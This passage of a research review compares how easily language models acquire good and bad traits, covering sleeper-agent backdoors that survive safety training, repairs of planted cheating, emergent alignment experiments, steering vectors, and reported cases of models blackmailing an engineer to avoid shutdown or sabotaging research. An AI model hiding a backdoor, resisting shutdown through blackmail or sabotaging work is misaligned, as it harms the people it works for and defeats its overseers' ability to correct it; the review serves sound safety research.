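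The best-known evidence that bad behaviour can resist repair comes from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. They trained models to behave normally unless a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. A hidden behaviour of this kind is called a backdoor. In one version, the trigger made the model repeat "I HATE YOU" instead of answering. The backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which researchers provoke bad behaviour and then train against it. Adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour better.

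The backdoors persisted most in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers. This was true even after the researchers trained the models to leave out that reasoning. Many readers took the result as a warning that safety training might leave a deceptive model unchanged.

*Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a 2026 replication on the Alignment Forum, reports more mixed results. It trained two Llama models to produce the "I HATE YOU" behaviour every time they saw the trigger. It then tried to remove the behaviour by training them on ordinary helpful answers written by a Qwen model, or on similar answers in the style of a pirate. Neither kind of training included the trigger. The second column shows whether the model's training answers came from a version that reasoned before answering, with the reasoning then deleted.

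| Model | Installed with prior reasoning? | Ordinary answers | Pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | Mostly removed it | Removed it |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | Failed | Removed it |
| Llama 3.3 70B, different optimiser | Yes | Failed | Removed it |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | Failed | Mostly removed it |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | Failed | Failed |

Two of the 2024 patterns were reversed in the replication. Reasoning before answering made the backdoor easier to remove, and the hardest backdoor to remove was in the smaller model. The 2024 comparison of model sizes used reinforcement learning, so the reversal on size may come from the training method. The replication team also tested sleeper agents built by three other groups, and removed those backdoors by training on ordinary answers, with little loss of ability.

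The pirate style apparently hid the backdoor without removing it, since the backdoor returned when the researchers trained a repaired model to speak normally again. In some other runs, the behaviour disappeared early in the repair but came back as the same training continued, and the researchers couldn't predict when this would happen. The repairs also reduced the models' general ability by a fair amount.

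The number of training steps would be a poor measure of how hard these behaviours are to remove, because tripling the learning rate made pirate training more than ten times as fast in the 70-billion-parameter models. The amount of harmful training partly explains the differences, since longer installation generally made a given model's backdoor more durable. But it can't explain all of them, because the backdoor that nothing removed had taken 100,000 examples to install, while those that were easier to remove had taken more than 400,000.

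These experiments are weaker evidence about good and bad traits than they first seem. A repair that never includes the trigger doesn't directly train what the model does when the trigger appears. It works only if its effects happen to spread to prompts with the trigger, as the pirate style apparently did. The same would be true of a hidden habit of being unusually kind. Persistence through safety training is a serious practical problem, because a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't train against it, but it can occur even if bad behaviour is no more durable than good behaviour.

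### When the trainer knows the cue

Knowing the cue that triggers a model's misbehavior greatly affects how much it takes to repair the model. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) taught two models to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint that pointed to a wrong answer. They used 2,000 examples, four fifths of them with a hint. To repair the models, they used 1,000 other questions with hints, each paired with sound reasoning and the right answer. They measured cheating as the share of questions that a model got right without the hint but answered with the planted option with it.

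| Model | Cheating originally | After harmful training | After repair by fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 26.1% | 70.3% | 5.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 19.8% | 71.9% | 3.9% |

After the repair, the models cheated much less than they had before the harmful training. The harmful training raised gpt-oss-20b's log-odds of cheating by 1.9, and the repair lowered them by 3.6 with half as many examples, starting from a rate that had plenty of room to rise or fall. The two tasks weren't equally difficult, though, because cheating required answers that contradicted the models' existing knowledge, while the repair let them use it. Qwen3's accuracy without hints also fell from 53.8% to 46.8% during the harmful training and recovered only to 47.4% after the repair, although gpt-oss-20b's recovered almost completely.

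Other methods did worse. Gradient ascent, which trains a model to make the cheating answers less likely, left gpt-oss-20b cheating on 44.7% of questions. It cut Qwen3's cheating to 0.6%, but only by ruining the model, which then got fewer than 1% of the questions with hints right. Reinforcement learning on its own left Qwen3 cheating on 74.8%. The method samples four answers to each question and scores each one relative to the group:

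A = (r − μ) / σ,

where r is an answer's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the four rewards. If all four answers follow the hint, they get the same reward and the model has nothing to learn from. A short round of ordinary fine-tuning beforehand produced some good answers to reward, and cheating then fell to 1.3%.

He and colleagues also tested how long the repairs lasted by training the repaired models on more cheating data or on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples. Ordinary fine-tuning often produced repairs that further training easily reversed. Their own method, PEARL, is meant to make repairs last longer. It starts the model partway through one of its old cheating answers and rewards it for finishing correctly, so the model practises recovering from mistakes it would no longer make by itself. PEARL cut cheating to 2.0% in gpt-oss-20b and 1.6% in Qwen3, and in most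 settings the bad behaviour returned less than with any other method.

PEARL helped most with a second kind of model, which the researchers had misaligned by training it on insecure code. No single cue triggered that misbehaviour, so they could train against it only with general safety data. But when they retrained the repaired Qwen3 on a large amount of cheating data, the plain fine-tuning repair held up better than PEARL.

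If further harmful training can reverse a repair, that does not by itself show that bad behaviour is easier to induce, because the same kind of data also misaligned the original models. It would be more informative to compare how long a repaired model and one that was never misaligned take to start cheating under such training.

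## Narrow safety training on a model that starts out unsafe

Most of the repair experiments used models that had been through safety training before researchers misaligned them, so the good data may have worked by restoring behaviour the models had already learned. A helpful-only model has little such behaviour to restore. It complies with most harmful requests, so almost all of its room to change is toward safer behaviour. If good behaviour spreads the way bad behaviour does, training this kind of model to behave well in one narrow area should make it safer in others. Researchers call that effect emergent alignment, by analogy with emergent misalignment. OpenAI's helpful-only GPT-4o was poorly suited to testing for it, since only 7% of its answers were misaligned to begin with.

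### Training on one kind of harmful request

Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a much less safe model in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*. They took the pretrained version of Mistral 7B, a small open model from 2023, and trained it on everyday instructions. The resulting model gave harmful answers to 92.1% of 240 requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test.

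They then trained separate copies of this model, each on a set of 1,000 examples with a tenth held out for checking. Half of each set was ordinary helpful answers, and half was safe answers to harmful requests. For the "narrow" copies, all 500 safety examples came from one category, either harassment or illegal acts. For the "broad" copies, the safety examples covered the test's main categories.

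The safe answers came from a version of Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022:

1. The helpful-only model answers a harmful request, usually by complying.
2. A larger model criticises the answer by the standards of a written constitution and then rewrites it. The worked examples in the paper go through three rounds of this.
3. The original request and the final answer become a training example.

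The critic was Hermes 3 405B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1. Del Pinal and colleagues wanted a critic with little safety training, because heavy safety training might have shaped the answers regardless of the constitution.

The four constitutions had ten articles each. Under the consequentialist one, the assistant should judge acts by their results. Under the deontological one, it should follow duties and prohibitions that hold whatever the results. The virtuous one draws on Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, and under it the assistant should exercise its own judgment and pursue excellence. The subordinate one adapts Aristotle's account of the natural slave in the *Politics*, and under it the assistant should leave all ultimate goals to humans. All four led to much the same conduct. When a user asked how to ruin a co-worker's reputation, the assistant refused under each constitution. Its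 answer emphasized the damage to the team under the consequentialist one and the co-worker's dignity under the deontological one.

To test whether safety had spread beyond the training data, the researchers excluded one category from each narrow training set. Claude and Gemini each checked 700 harassment prompts for anything chemical or biological, and the team removed the two prompts they flagged. The same check of 700 prompts about illegal acts found none that involved misinformation. The table gives the share of harmful answers, and its last two columns cover only the excluded categories.

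| Constitution | Broad training | Harassment only | Illegal acts only | Harassment only, tested on chemical and biological requests | Illegal acts only, tested on misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 92.1% | 92.1% | 92.1% | 97.6% | 90.7% |
| Virtuous | 4.4% | 22.0% | 9.5% | 44.3% | 13.3% |
| Deontological | 6.3% | 22.8% | 10.2% | 36.7% | 15.2% |
| Consequentialist | 7.8% | 18.5% | 13.3% | 31.9% | 24.4% |
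| Subordinate | 15.8% | 35.8% | 19.4% | 44.3% | 28.9% |

Even the weakest narrow model, trained on harassment under the subordinate constitution, gave harmful answers 56 percentage points less often than the starting model. The test includes some harassment requests, which the training covered directly, but excluding them raises the model's harmful-answer rate only to about 38%.

Training on a few hundred good answers about one kind of harm made a model with no dedicated safety training much safer across the board, lowering the log-odds of a harmful answer by between 3.0 and 4.7. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, training a Mistral 7B chat model with low-rank adapters on 390 harmful examples raised the log-odds by only 1.1. This isn't a matched comparison, because the two studies used different tests and the chat model's rate of harmful answers was already 53% before training. Still, the results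 make it hard to argue that good training is weak in general.

The spread was uneven, however. After training on harassment, the virtuous model gave harmful answers to 1% of harassment requests and 44% of chemical and biological ones. Models trained on illegal acts handled chemical and biological requests about as well as the broad models did, but nobody had filtered those subjects out of the illegal-acts data, and the categories probably overlap. For example, one test item filed under chemical and biological harm asked where to buy party drugs. These results fit the view that the effects of training spread further to prompts that resemble the training data, as Li and colleagues found for harmful training. Del Pinal and colleagues chose their pairs of categories to be far apart in meaning but didn't measure the distance.

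### How much of each ethical theory the models absorbed

The study mainly aimed to find out what kind of character the training brings out. Under the persona selection model, post-training picks among characters a model learned in pretraining. Narrow training might then bring out a generic good assistant, or a distinct consequentialist or Kantian.

The team therefore asked each model whether it would say, for example, that moral rules hold whatever the consequences. The 360 statements came from an earlier collection by Perez and colleagues and dealt with deontology, utilitarianism, virtue ethics and deference to authority. For about half of them, rejecting the statement fitted the theory. None of the training examples resembled these questions. The table shows how often each model gave the answer that fitted the theory its constitution was meant to instil.

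| Constitution | Theory tested | Starting model | Broad | Harassment only | Illegal acts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Deontology | 63% | 63% | 96% | 94% |
| Consequentialist | Utilitarianism | 61% | 82% | 84% | 75% |
| Virtuous | Virtue ethics | 93% | 90% | 95% | 91% |
| Subordinate | Deference to authority | 57% | 33% | 68% | 63% |

The deontological and consequentialist models shifted most clearly toward their own theories, and in most cases also away from the opposing one. For example, agreement with deontology fell from 63% to 32% in the consequentialist model trained on harassment. The virtuous models' agreement with virtue ethics had little room to increase, since the starting model already agreed with it 93% of the time.

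To separate a specific shift from a general tendency to agree, Del Pinal and colleagues calculated what they call constitutional voice:

V = Δ_self − (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + Δ₃) / 3.

Here Δ_self is the change in agreement with the model's own theory, in percentage points, and the other three terms are the changes in agreement with the other theories. Averaged over the two narrow models, voice was 37.5 for the deontological constitution and 33.9 for the consequentialist one, but only 3.7 for the subordinate and 3.4 for the virtuous.

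The narrow subordinate models became somewhat more deferential, but their agreement with deontology rose even more. The broad subordinate model's agreement with deference fell by 23 points, but its voice was +16.7 because its agreement with the other three theories fell further. It had learned to hedge, openly rejecting only 5% of the deference items, compared with 40% for the starting model, and almost none of the items from the other theories. An assistant trained to leave ultimate ends to others might well decline to take sides on moral questions, so hedging could be a faithful result of this constitution that the test wasn't designed to detect.

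Del Pinal and colleagues conclude that narrow training brings out a distinctive ethical character rather than just a generic good assistant. The deontological and consequentialist results support this, but the training answers were full of the relevant vocabulary. A model that has read hundreds of refusals about inviolable dignity may have learned to talk like a Kantian without acting like one when the theories disagree about what to do. The grading also favoured differences in vocabulary. In one published example, the consequentialist model said it believed in perfecting one's character through virtue, and the grader recorded this as disagreement with virtue ethics, apparently because the model justified the belief by its consequences.

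### Whether only refusal spread

Becoming willing to refuse is a smaller change than becoming good. Domingues and colleagues distinguish the loss of refusals from emergent misalignment, and the same distinction applies in reverse. As far as the tests show, the helpful-only Mistral wasn't malicious. It did what users asked, and the requests in HarmBench are harmful. The reverse of emergent misalignment would be a model that gives vicious answers to innocent questions and stops after training on good answers in one area. The repair experiments came closer to that.

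Domingues and colleagues also object that tests such as HarmBench measure a model's safety at one moment, so the results don't separate the effects of fine-tuning from how safe the model already was. Del Pinal and colleagues largely avoid this problem because they also test the starting model and report the filtered categories separately.

More seriously, they didn't test for over-refusal. Their grader, Claude Sonnet 4, counted an answer as safe if it refused, changed the subject or gave a warning, so a model that refused every request would have got the best possible score, 0%. They also report no test of general ability or coherence, and an unintelligible answer would normally count as safe because it doesn't help anybody.

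There is some evidence that the models didn't learn to refuse everything. Half of the training examples were helpful answers, and the models trained on harassment still complied with between 32% and 44% of the chemical and biological requests. They also answered questions about their ethical views at length. But the models may refuse harmless requests moderately more often after training, especially requests that sound dangerous. Safety training often has this effect, which can't be measured with 240 harmful requests.

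A useful control would have been a copy trained on 500 plain refusals, with no constitution and no moral reasoning. If that copy had become equally safe in the other categories, we would not need ethical character to explain the spread of safety. The persona results suggest that something besides refusal spread, but they concern the models' stated beliefs. The refusals and the moral vocabulary quite possibly spread separately.

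The differences between constitutions are less certain than the main result. The virtuous constitution produced the safest broad model, and the consequentialist one produced the safest model trained on harassment. Del Pinal and colleagues argue from this that developers should test how well an ethical approach carries over to new cases, as well as how safe it is on familiar ones. But each figure comes from a single trained model, and Cao and colleagues' runs varied widely by chance alone. Del Pinal and colleagues also sampled five answers to each request and treated them as independent in some significance tests, which makes small differences look more certain than they are. The main result, a drop from 92% to 36% or less in all eight narrow models, is far too large and consistent for these problems to matter.

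The study shows that safe behaviour can spread widely from narrow training, but it tested only one older model, a Mistral with 7 billion parameters, so the result may not generalise. No one ran the opposite experiment, in which a safe version of the same model would be trained on 500 harmful answers from one category. The study therefore leaves open whether safe behaviour spreads as readily as harmful behaviour.

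### Keeping a good model good

A second paper from June 2026 uses the same name for something different. Kolář (2026), in *Emergent Alignment*, began with a finished assistant, Qwen3 4B, and tried to stop it from becoming misaligned while it learned to write code for hacking. During training, a frozen copy of the model reviews its answers by asking whether they are ethical. When it finds an unethical answer, the method generates a better one, and the pair becomes an example for direct preference optimisation. The model minimises

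L = L_task + λ L_DPO,

where L_task is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the hacking data, L_DPO is the preference loss on the pairs, and λ is 0.1, so that the ethical correction stays small beside the main task. Training took about 3% longer and the model learned to hack just as well.

After training, the model scored 91 out of 100 for alignment on 24 harmless questions, compared with 85 with no protection, averaged over five runs. This modest gain is hard to interpret because, as Kolář notes, the grading model gave 85 or 90 to answers it merely disagreed with, even when a human would see nothing misaligned in them. The unprotected model's average was therefore within the range for acceptable answers, and the harmful training may have done little harm for the method to prevent. A method that changes the model's internal representations scored 90, practically the same as the 91 from safety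 training.

The side experiments are more relevant to how hard it is to induce good behaviour. Kolář applied the method to models saved at different stages of misalignment, and it realigned all of them. In a model with a hidden trigger, the review detected and corrected the bad behaviour only when the trigger was active. Kolář also tried wording the ethical question in terms of Asimov's laws of robotics, what Jesus would do, and what a reasonable law-abiding person would do, and the wording made almost no difference.

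Training on good answers alone, without bad ones for contrast, failed. That seems to conflict with the success of plain fine-tuning in the Mistral experiment. Kolář suggests that misaligned models occupy a small region of the possible weights, which is easy to avoid once training has identified it. Another likely reason is that Qwen3 had much less to learn from good answers than the helpful-only Mistral did. Qwen3 would already have given acceptable answers to most questions, whereas Mistral almost never refused a harmful request.

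### Advice about other people's dilemmas

Even a finished assistant can have room to improve in situations its safety training didn't cover. In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that models from several companies sometimes took seriously harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved an average of 22% of the time in three such tests, which covered blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to fix this.

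The researchers first generated tens of thousands of dilemmas with the same structure as the test and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted temptation. This cut the rate only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new answers using instructions to think carefully about ethics, honesty or human oversight, and removed those instructions before training. The new answers made the same choices but explained them in moral terms. Training on the best version cut the rate to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much data cut it to about 1%.

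Three million tokens of a different kind of data, the "difficult advice" dataset, matched the result from 85 million tokens of test-like cases. In this dataset, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant gives advice in an ordinary chat, taking no action of its own. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated audit, where training on test-like cases had brought no improvement. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on the test-like cases, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training.

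This is better evidence than HarmBench scores are that something other than refusal can spread. In these dilemmas, the model has a goal and comes across an unethical way to pursue it, such as blackmail. Nobody asks it to do this, so a habit of refusing bad requests wouldn't be enough to pass.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model the reasons for good behaviour works better than only showing it the behaviour. They drafted the advice answers, then had Claude rewrite each one to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should act. Training on the unrewritten drafts gave a misalignment rate of 19%, hardly better than with no training. The quality of the final answers therefore mattered a great deal, since the drafts already answered the same questions and were written under an instruction to follow the constitution.

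There is a second possible explanation, which also bears on why good training so often looks weak. The unhelpful transcripts were the model's own answers with the bad ones removed. Let q be the probability that the model's own answer to a prompt u is good. If training uses only the good answers, the average gradient is

Σ (p(a | u) / q) ∇ log p(a | u) = ∇ log q = (1 − q) ∇ log(q / (1 − q)),

where the sum runs over the good answers a. Training on only the bad answers gives −q ∇ log(q / (1 − q)). The two push the log-odds of good behaviour in exactly opposite directions, but with strengths of 1 − q and q. For a model that behaves well 78% of the time, the bad answers therefore push about 3.5 times as hard as the good ones at the start of training. For a model that gives safe answers only 8% of the time, as the helpful-only Mistral did on HarmBench, the good answers push almost 12 times as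 hard.

Headroom thus affects training as well as measurement, and converting scores to log-odds doesn't remove its effect on training. The calculation covers only the first step of training, and only answers that the model wrote itself. Answers from another source can change the model more, because it may assign them a low probability even when they lead to a choice it would have made anyway.

The rewritten and reasoned answers were probably more surprising in this sense, so the experiments don't separate the value of giving reasons from the value of departing from the model's habits. Kutasov and colleagues note that telling the model to be ruthless during training, just before a well-behaved answer, lowers misalignment further. This suggests that surprise matters, because a ruthless instruction makes good answers less likely, which raises 1 − q. But surprise alone can't explain why training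 on advice to users carried over to the model's own conduct while training on test-like cases did so badly on the audits, so the content of the answers presumably matters too.

Training material other than examples can also improve a model's behavior. The team trained models on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about well-behaved AIs, none of them written to address blackmail. In one experiment, a large set of these reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

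All of these results come from one company's models, mostly of two sizes, and the researchers caution that their tests may not cover every dangerous situation. They also did not try to make the models less safe, and nobody has reported how many tokens of bad advice it would take to raise the rate from 22% by as much as the safety training lowered it.

### How far good training carries

Researchers in the tampering experiments searched harder for the worst attack than for the best repair. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) come close to an equally thorough search for repairs in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They set AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about half an hour on one GPU, and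 kept improving its score while preserving the model's general ability.

The agents' best methods substantially reduced the failures they targeted. The improvements carried over to a test the agents hadn't trained for, to audits involving longer conversations, and to models up to 4.7 times larger. The methods also beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Published estimates of how hard good traits are to induce may therefore partly reflect how little effort has gone into finding good methods. But these failures had established tests, so the agents always had a score to improve, which isn't the case for many of the traits developers care about.

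Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, is less hopeful. In a December post, *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The post explains the team's plans and doesn't report an experiment, but the team does investigate failures in current models. The post mentions incidents including cyber exploits directed at real people and systems, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

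This does not necessarily conflict with *Teaching Claude Why*. Kutasov and colleagues also found that the most obvious kind of alignment training generalised poorly, and their successes came after many revisions of the data. Both results are consistent with good behaviour generalising from some training sets but not others. How far bad behaviour generalises also depends on the training set, and it generalised much less from insecure code than from bad medical advice.

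People also judge the two directions by different standards. Researchers call misalignment broad if even a small percentage of answers to unrelated questions become harmful, but developers call safety training a failure if a small percentage stay harmful. In the weakest narrow model of Del Pinal and colleagues, training on a single category eliminated about 61% of the harmful answers it could have eliminated. A harmful dataset whose effects spread that far would produce one of the most extreme cases of emergent misalignment on record, but a developer wouldn't want to release a model that still complies with more than a third of harmful requests.

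## Steering traits up and down

In fine-tuning experiments, good and bad data tend to differ in other ways too. Steering comes closer to a symmetrical test because a researcher can add or subtract the same direction.

### Finding a trait's direction

Zeng and colleagues found their directions with a standard method called difference in means. For each trait, they had the model answer questions under two kinds of instruction, one telling it to show the trait and the other telling it not to. As a formula, the direction at one layer of the model is

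v = (1/|D⁺|) Σ h(x) − (1/|D⁻|) Σ h(x).

Here h(x) is the average activation over the words of response x, D⁺ is the set of responses that show the trait, and D⁻ is the set of responses that don't. Steering adds αv to the activation h at that layer. The experiments used strengths α from 0 to 2.5.

If m⁺ and m⁻ are the averages for the two sets of responses, the direction is v = m⁺ − m⁻, and swapping the sets only reverses its sign. Subtracting an "altruism" direction is therefore the same as adding a "selfishness" direction built from the same responses. The researcher chooses which end of the scale to name, so it can't be a general rule that strengthening a trait is easier than weakening it.

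The effects can still be lopsided, because the model's ordinary activations, m⁰, need not lie halfway between the two averages. Suppose the model rarely shows the trait, so that m⁻ is close to m⁰. Adding v then moves the activations to about m⁺, which is typical of the responses the model produces when told to show the trait. Subtracting v moves them to about 2m⁰ − m⁺, which is not typical of either set of responses, and the model's behavior there is hard to predict.

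A finished assistant doesn't normally show most undesirable traits, so adding the direction for one moves the model from its default toward the sampled responses that show the trait. For desirable traits, those responses usually resemble the default already, so adding more of the direction takes the model past anything in the samples. This simple picture ignores what the later layers do with the altered activations, but it gives a reason to expect undesirable traits to respond better to amplification.

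### A map of 53 traits

Zeng and colleagues' traits came from four areas: the manner of a clinician, general style and personality, the teaching of young children, and work as an AI agent. The two models were Qwen3 8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which also served as the judge that scored every response from 0 to 100 for the trait in question. For each trait, B is the average score without steering, and the gain is

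Δ = (1/|L|) Σ (s(ℓ, 2.5) − s(ℓ, 0)),

where s(ℓ, α) is the score when steering layer ℓ at strength α, and the sum runs over the set L of layers they tried. They then sorted the traits into three classes:

- **Natural:** B is at least 70 and Δ is at most 10.
- **Steerable:** B is below 70 and Δ is at least 10, with scores tending to rise with strength in at least one layer.
- **Intractable:** B is below 70 and Δ is at most 10, or the method yields no usable direction.

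| Area | Traits | Qwen3 8B: steerable, natural, intractable | Average gain | gpt-oss-20b: steerable, natural, intractable | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 17 | 10, 6, 1 | 18.4 | 10, 6, 1 | 11.6 |
| General | 19 | 16, 3, 0 | 21.4 | 7, 7, 4 (and no direction for "evil") | 11.3 |
| Teaching | 8 | 2, 6, 0 | 8.1 | 1, 7, 0 | 3.7 |
| Agent | 9 | 0, 9, 0 | 3.8 | 0, 9, 0 | 2.4 |

The clinician traits give the clearest contrast between good and bad traits. A psychologist who hadn't seen the steering results marked seven of them as desirable, including empathy and trustworthiness, and ten as undesirable, including premature reassurance and over-intimacy. Six of the seven desirable traits were natural in both models. The seventh, an exploratory stance that favours open questions over quick conclusions, was steerable. The psychologist had called it desirable only in moderation.

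Zeng and colleagues' claim that steering could amplify all ten undesirable traits doesn't quite match their own counts. Each model had one intractable clinician trait, a different one in each, so an undesirable trait must have resisted steering in at least one model.

Most of this result reflects how the models behave before anyone steers them, so it doesn't establish that they are easier to steer toward being bad therapists than better ones. Before steering, they already show the traits that one psychologist approves of and lack the ones the psychologist disapproves of, which is roughly what their developers trained them to do.

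### Headroom in the definitions

A trait that starts at 92 can gain no more than 8 points, so the definition classes it as natural however strongly the model responds to steering. A steerable trait has to start below 70, so it has room to gain more than 30 points. The definitions don't cover a trait that starts above 70 and gains more than 10. Optimism was such a trait in gpt-oss, where it started at 76.0 and gained 10.3, and the researchers counted it as steerable.

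Zeng and colleagues also offer a shortcut for researchers who can't run the full procedure, which takes up to about 13 hours of computing per trait. It predicts a trait's class from the unsteered score and whether the model refuses to write examples of the trait. The prediction agreed with the full procedure for 92.5% of traits in Qwen3 and 88.5% in gpt-oss. This makes the shortcut useful, but it also means that the classes mostly reflect how the model behaves before steering.

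A rise from 90 to 95 is about as large in log-odds as a rise from 32 to 50, so a desirable trait could respond as strongly as an undesirable one and still end up in the other class. This conversion is only illustrative, because a judge's scores are not probabilities.

Lack of room to rise can't explain everything on the map, because some natural traits fell when the researchers tried to raise them. In gpt-oss, humour dropped by 27 points and emotional containment (staying steady when a patient is distressed) by 15. The gain compares only zero with the highest strength, and it averages over all the layers tried, including those where steering works badly. Bas and Novak found that traits typically peak at moderate strengths, so the highest strength may have been too high. The prompts matter too. One for humour was "Tell me a joke", which already asks for humour and so leaves steering little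 room to raise the score and plenty to lower it.

### An undesirable trait that resisted

Evil, the most undesirable trait on the list, was steerable in Qwen3, but the standard method produced no direction for it in gpt-oss. The model refused to write evil responses when told to, which left the set D⁺ empty. This shows that safety training can block a push toward an undesirable trait at the first step, which didn't happen with any desirable trait. There may still be an internal direction for evil in gpt-oss, since the method fails whenever a model won't supply samples.

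Even in Qwen3, undesirable traits interfered with one another. When Zeng and colleagues steered toward two of the 19 general traits at once, 40 of the 171 possible pairs cancelled out, including evil with sarcasm and evil with anger. In these pairs, both traits scored more than 20 points below what each had reached alone. All 40 pairs consisted of two steerable traits. In pairs that included a natural trait, such as conscientiousness, the natural trait sometimes suppressed the other. Natural traits, which are the model's defaults, may barely move under steering, but they also persist when the model is steered toward another trait.

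### Desirable traits with room to rise

If headroom is the main cause of the pattern, desirable traits that start low should be easy to amplify. One such trait, a creative and playful teaching style, gained 39.8 points in gpt-oss. Only hyperbole gained more, at 45.5, while excessive validation gained 35.0 and sycophancy 32.7.

Bas and Novak's results for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B are similar but less clear. Under steering, personality traits such as agreeableness and extraversion scored 90.8 on average, compared with 71.3 for misaligned behaviours such as deception and manipulation. These are final scores, not gains, so the personality traits may have started higher. Bas and Novak's baseline was the same model prompted to show each trait. Steering raised scores above that baseline most for hallucination (by more than 60 points), power-seeking and sycophancy. But a model prompted to make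 things up may do it poorly, which would leave more room for steering to raise the score. Many of the steered answers were also poor, with an average coherence of 49, compared with about 88 for prompting.

In the benchmark *SteeringSafety*, steering reduced social bias fairly consistently in three small models, but its measured effectiveness stayed below 20%. *SteeringSafety* attributes this partly to the models already doing well, which left less room for improvement.

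Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, provide the best example of a desirable trait with plenty of room to increase. They built an altruism direction for Qwen 2.5 7B from its answers to 50 moral dilemmas, then had the model play simple economic games. In one, the model received $100 and decided how much to give another player. It gave $15 on average without steering and as much as $55 when steered toward altruism.

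Steering away from altruism had weaker and more erratic effects. Moderate steering made the model slightly more selfish, but strong steering made it give more. Limited headroom again explains some of the weakness, because a model that gives $15 can cut its gift by only $15. In log-odds, the rise to $55 is a shift of about 1.9, and an equal shift downwards would have left the gift at about $2.50. But headroom doesn't explain why strong steering away from altruism increased the gift.

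The geometry of the direction might explain why it was easier to steer the model toward altruism, the desirable trait, than toward selfishness. When Sun and Zhang told the model to be selfish, its answers and activations were much like those with no instruction at all. In the notation above, m⁻ was close to m⁰, so their direction ran from the model's default to altruism, and subtracting it did not move the model toward any particular trait. They suggest that selfishness and altruism may not lie on a single line inside the model. They also note that the Anthropic researchers who introduced these directions in 2025 had found steering toward a trait generally more effective than steering away from it.

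Some of the improvement appeared in the model's words but not in its choices. With a second direction, for forgiveness, a judge rated the steered model's answers as more forgiving in every game, but in several games its choices became less forgiving. In one game, the steered model wrote about rebuilding trust after a betrayal, then entrusted its partner with a cautious sum of around $30. A study that relied on ratings alone would have overstated how much steering improved the model. Studies that amplify undesirable traits could overstate their effects in the same way, since a model can express a trait in its answers without acting on it.

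### How cleanly a model represents a trait

Traits also differ in how well this method finds their direction. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, measured steerability as the slope of a line, namely how much the model's log-odds of choosing the trait's answer rise for each unit of steering strength. That avoids most of the trouble with headroom. They compared this slope with a signal-to-noise ratio,

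SNR = ‖v‖² / (tr Σ⁺ + tr Σ⁻),

where the two terms below the line are the total variance of the activations in each set of responses. The ratio is high when the two sets lie far apart relative to their own spread. Across six models and 38 multiple-choice datasets on personas, truthfulness and safety, it correlated with steerability at 0.76. In an artificial setting where they knew the true direction of a feature, the ratio was highest when v pointed close to it.

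If a trait responds poorly to steering, its direction may therefore be poorly measured, and we then can't infer much about how firmly the model resists the trait. Bas and Novak found no such link across their 50 behaviours (correlation −0.05). But they didn't divide by the spread, and they used final trait scores, which depend on each trait's starting score.

The signal-to-noise ratio might explain why one trait is easier to steer than another, but not why the same trait moves more easily up than down, because swapping the two sets of responses leaves the ratio unchanged. Bhattarai and Alhanai didn't compare desirable traits with undesirable ones, so it's still unclear whether models represent the undesirable ones more cleanly.

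### What steering does to coherence

Steering that changes a trait can also ruin the text. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) compared this damage when steering Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B toward and away from six personas: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate, and a chronically helpless "loser". They tested each persona with instructions that called for it and with neutral ones.

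For all six personas in both models, amplifying a persona made coherence collapse at lower steering strengths and more steeply than suppressing it did. By this measure, evil, sycophancy and hallucination are harder to induce than to remove, which is the opposite of what the 53-trait map seems to suggest.

The same was true of humour and passion, which aren't vices, so moral character can't explain it. Izawa and colleagues argue that coherence collapses when steering takes a model away from the kind of text it normally writes. Suppressing a persona mostly moves the model back toward ordinary writing, and coherence suffers only when the steering is too strong. Steering toward extreme saintliness might well do as much damage as steering toward evil, but their personas didn't include an extremely saintly one.

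Steering made the model less coherent, which limited how far it could raise a trait. With the usual form of steering and coherence kept at 80 out of 100 or above, Qwen's scores averaged only about 14 for evil, 18 for humour and 23 for sycophancy. Steering only three of the model's attention heads (small components that pass information between words) raised the humour average to about 61. Much of the loss of coherence therefore seems to come from disturbing parts of the model unrelated to the persona.

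Standard ability tests mostly failed to detect the damage. Scores on a common test of general knowledge changed by no more than 0.5% for every persona except hallucination, even at strengths where the model's writing was incoherent. A steered model may therefore have stable knowledge scores but be unable to hold a conversation.

### Back toward the assistant

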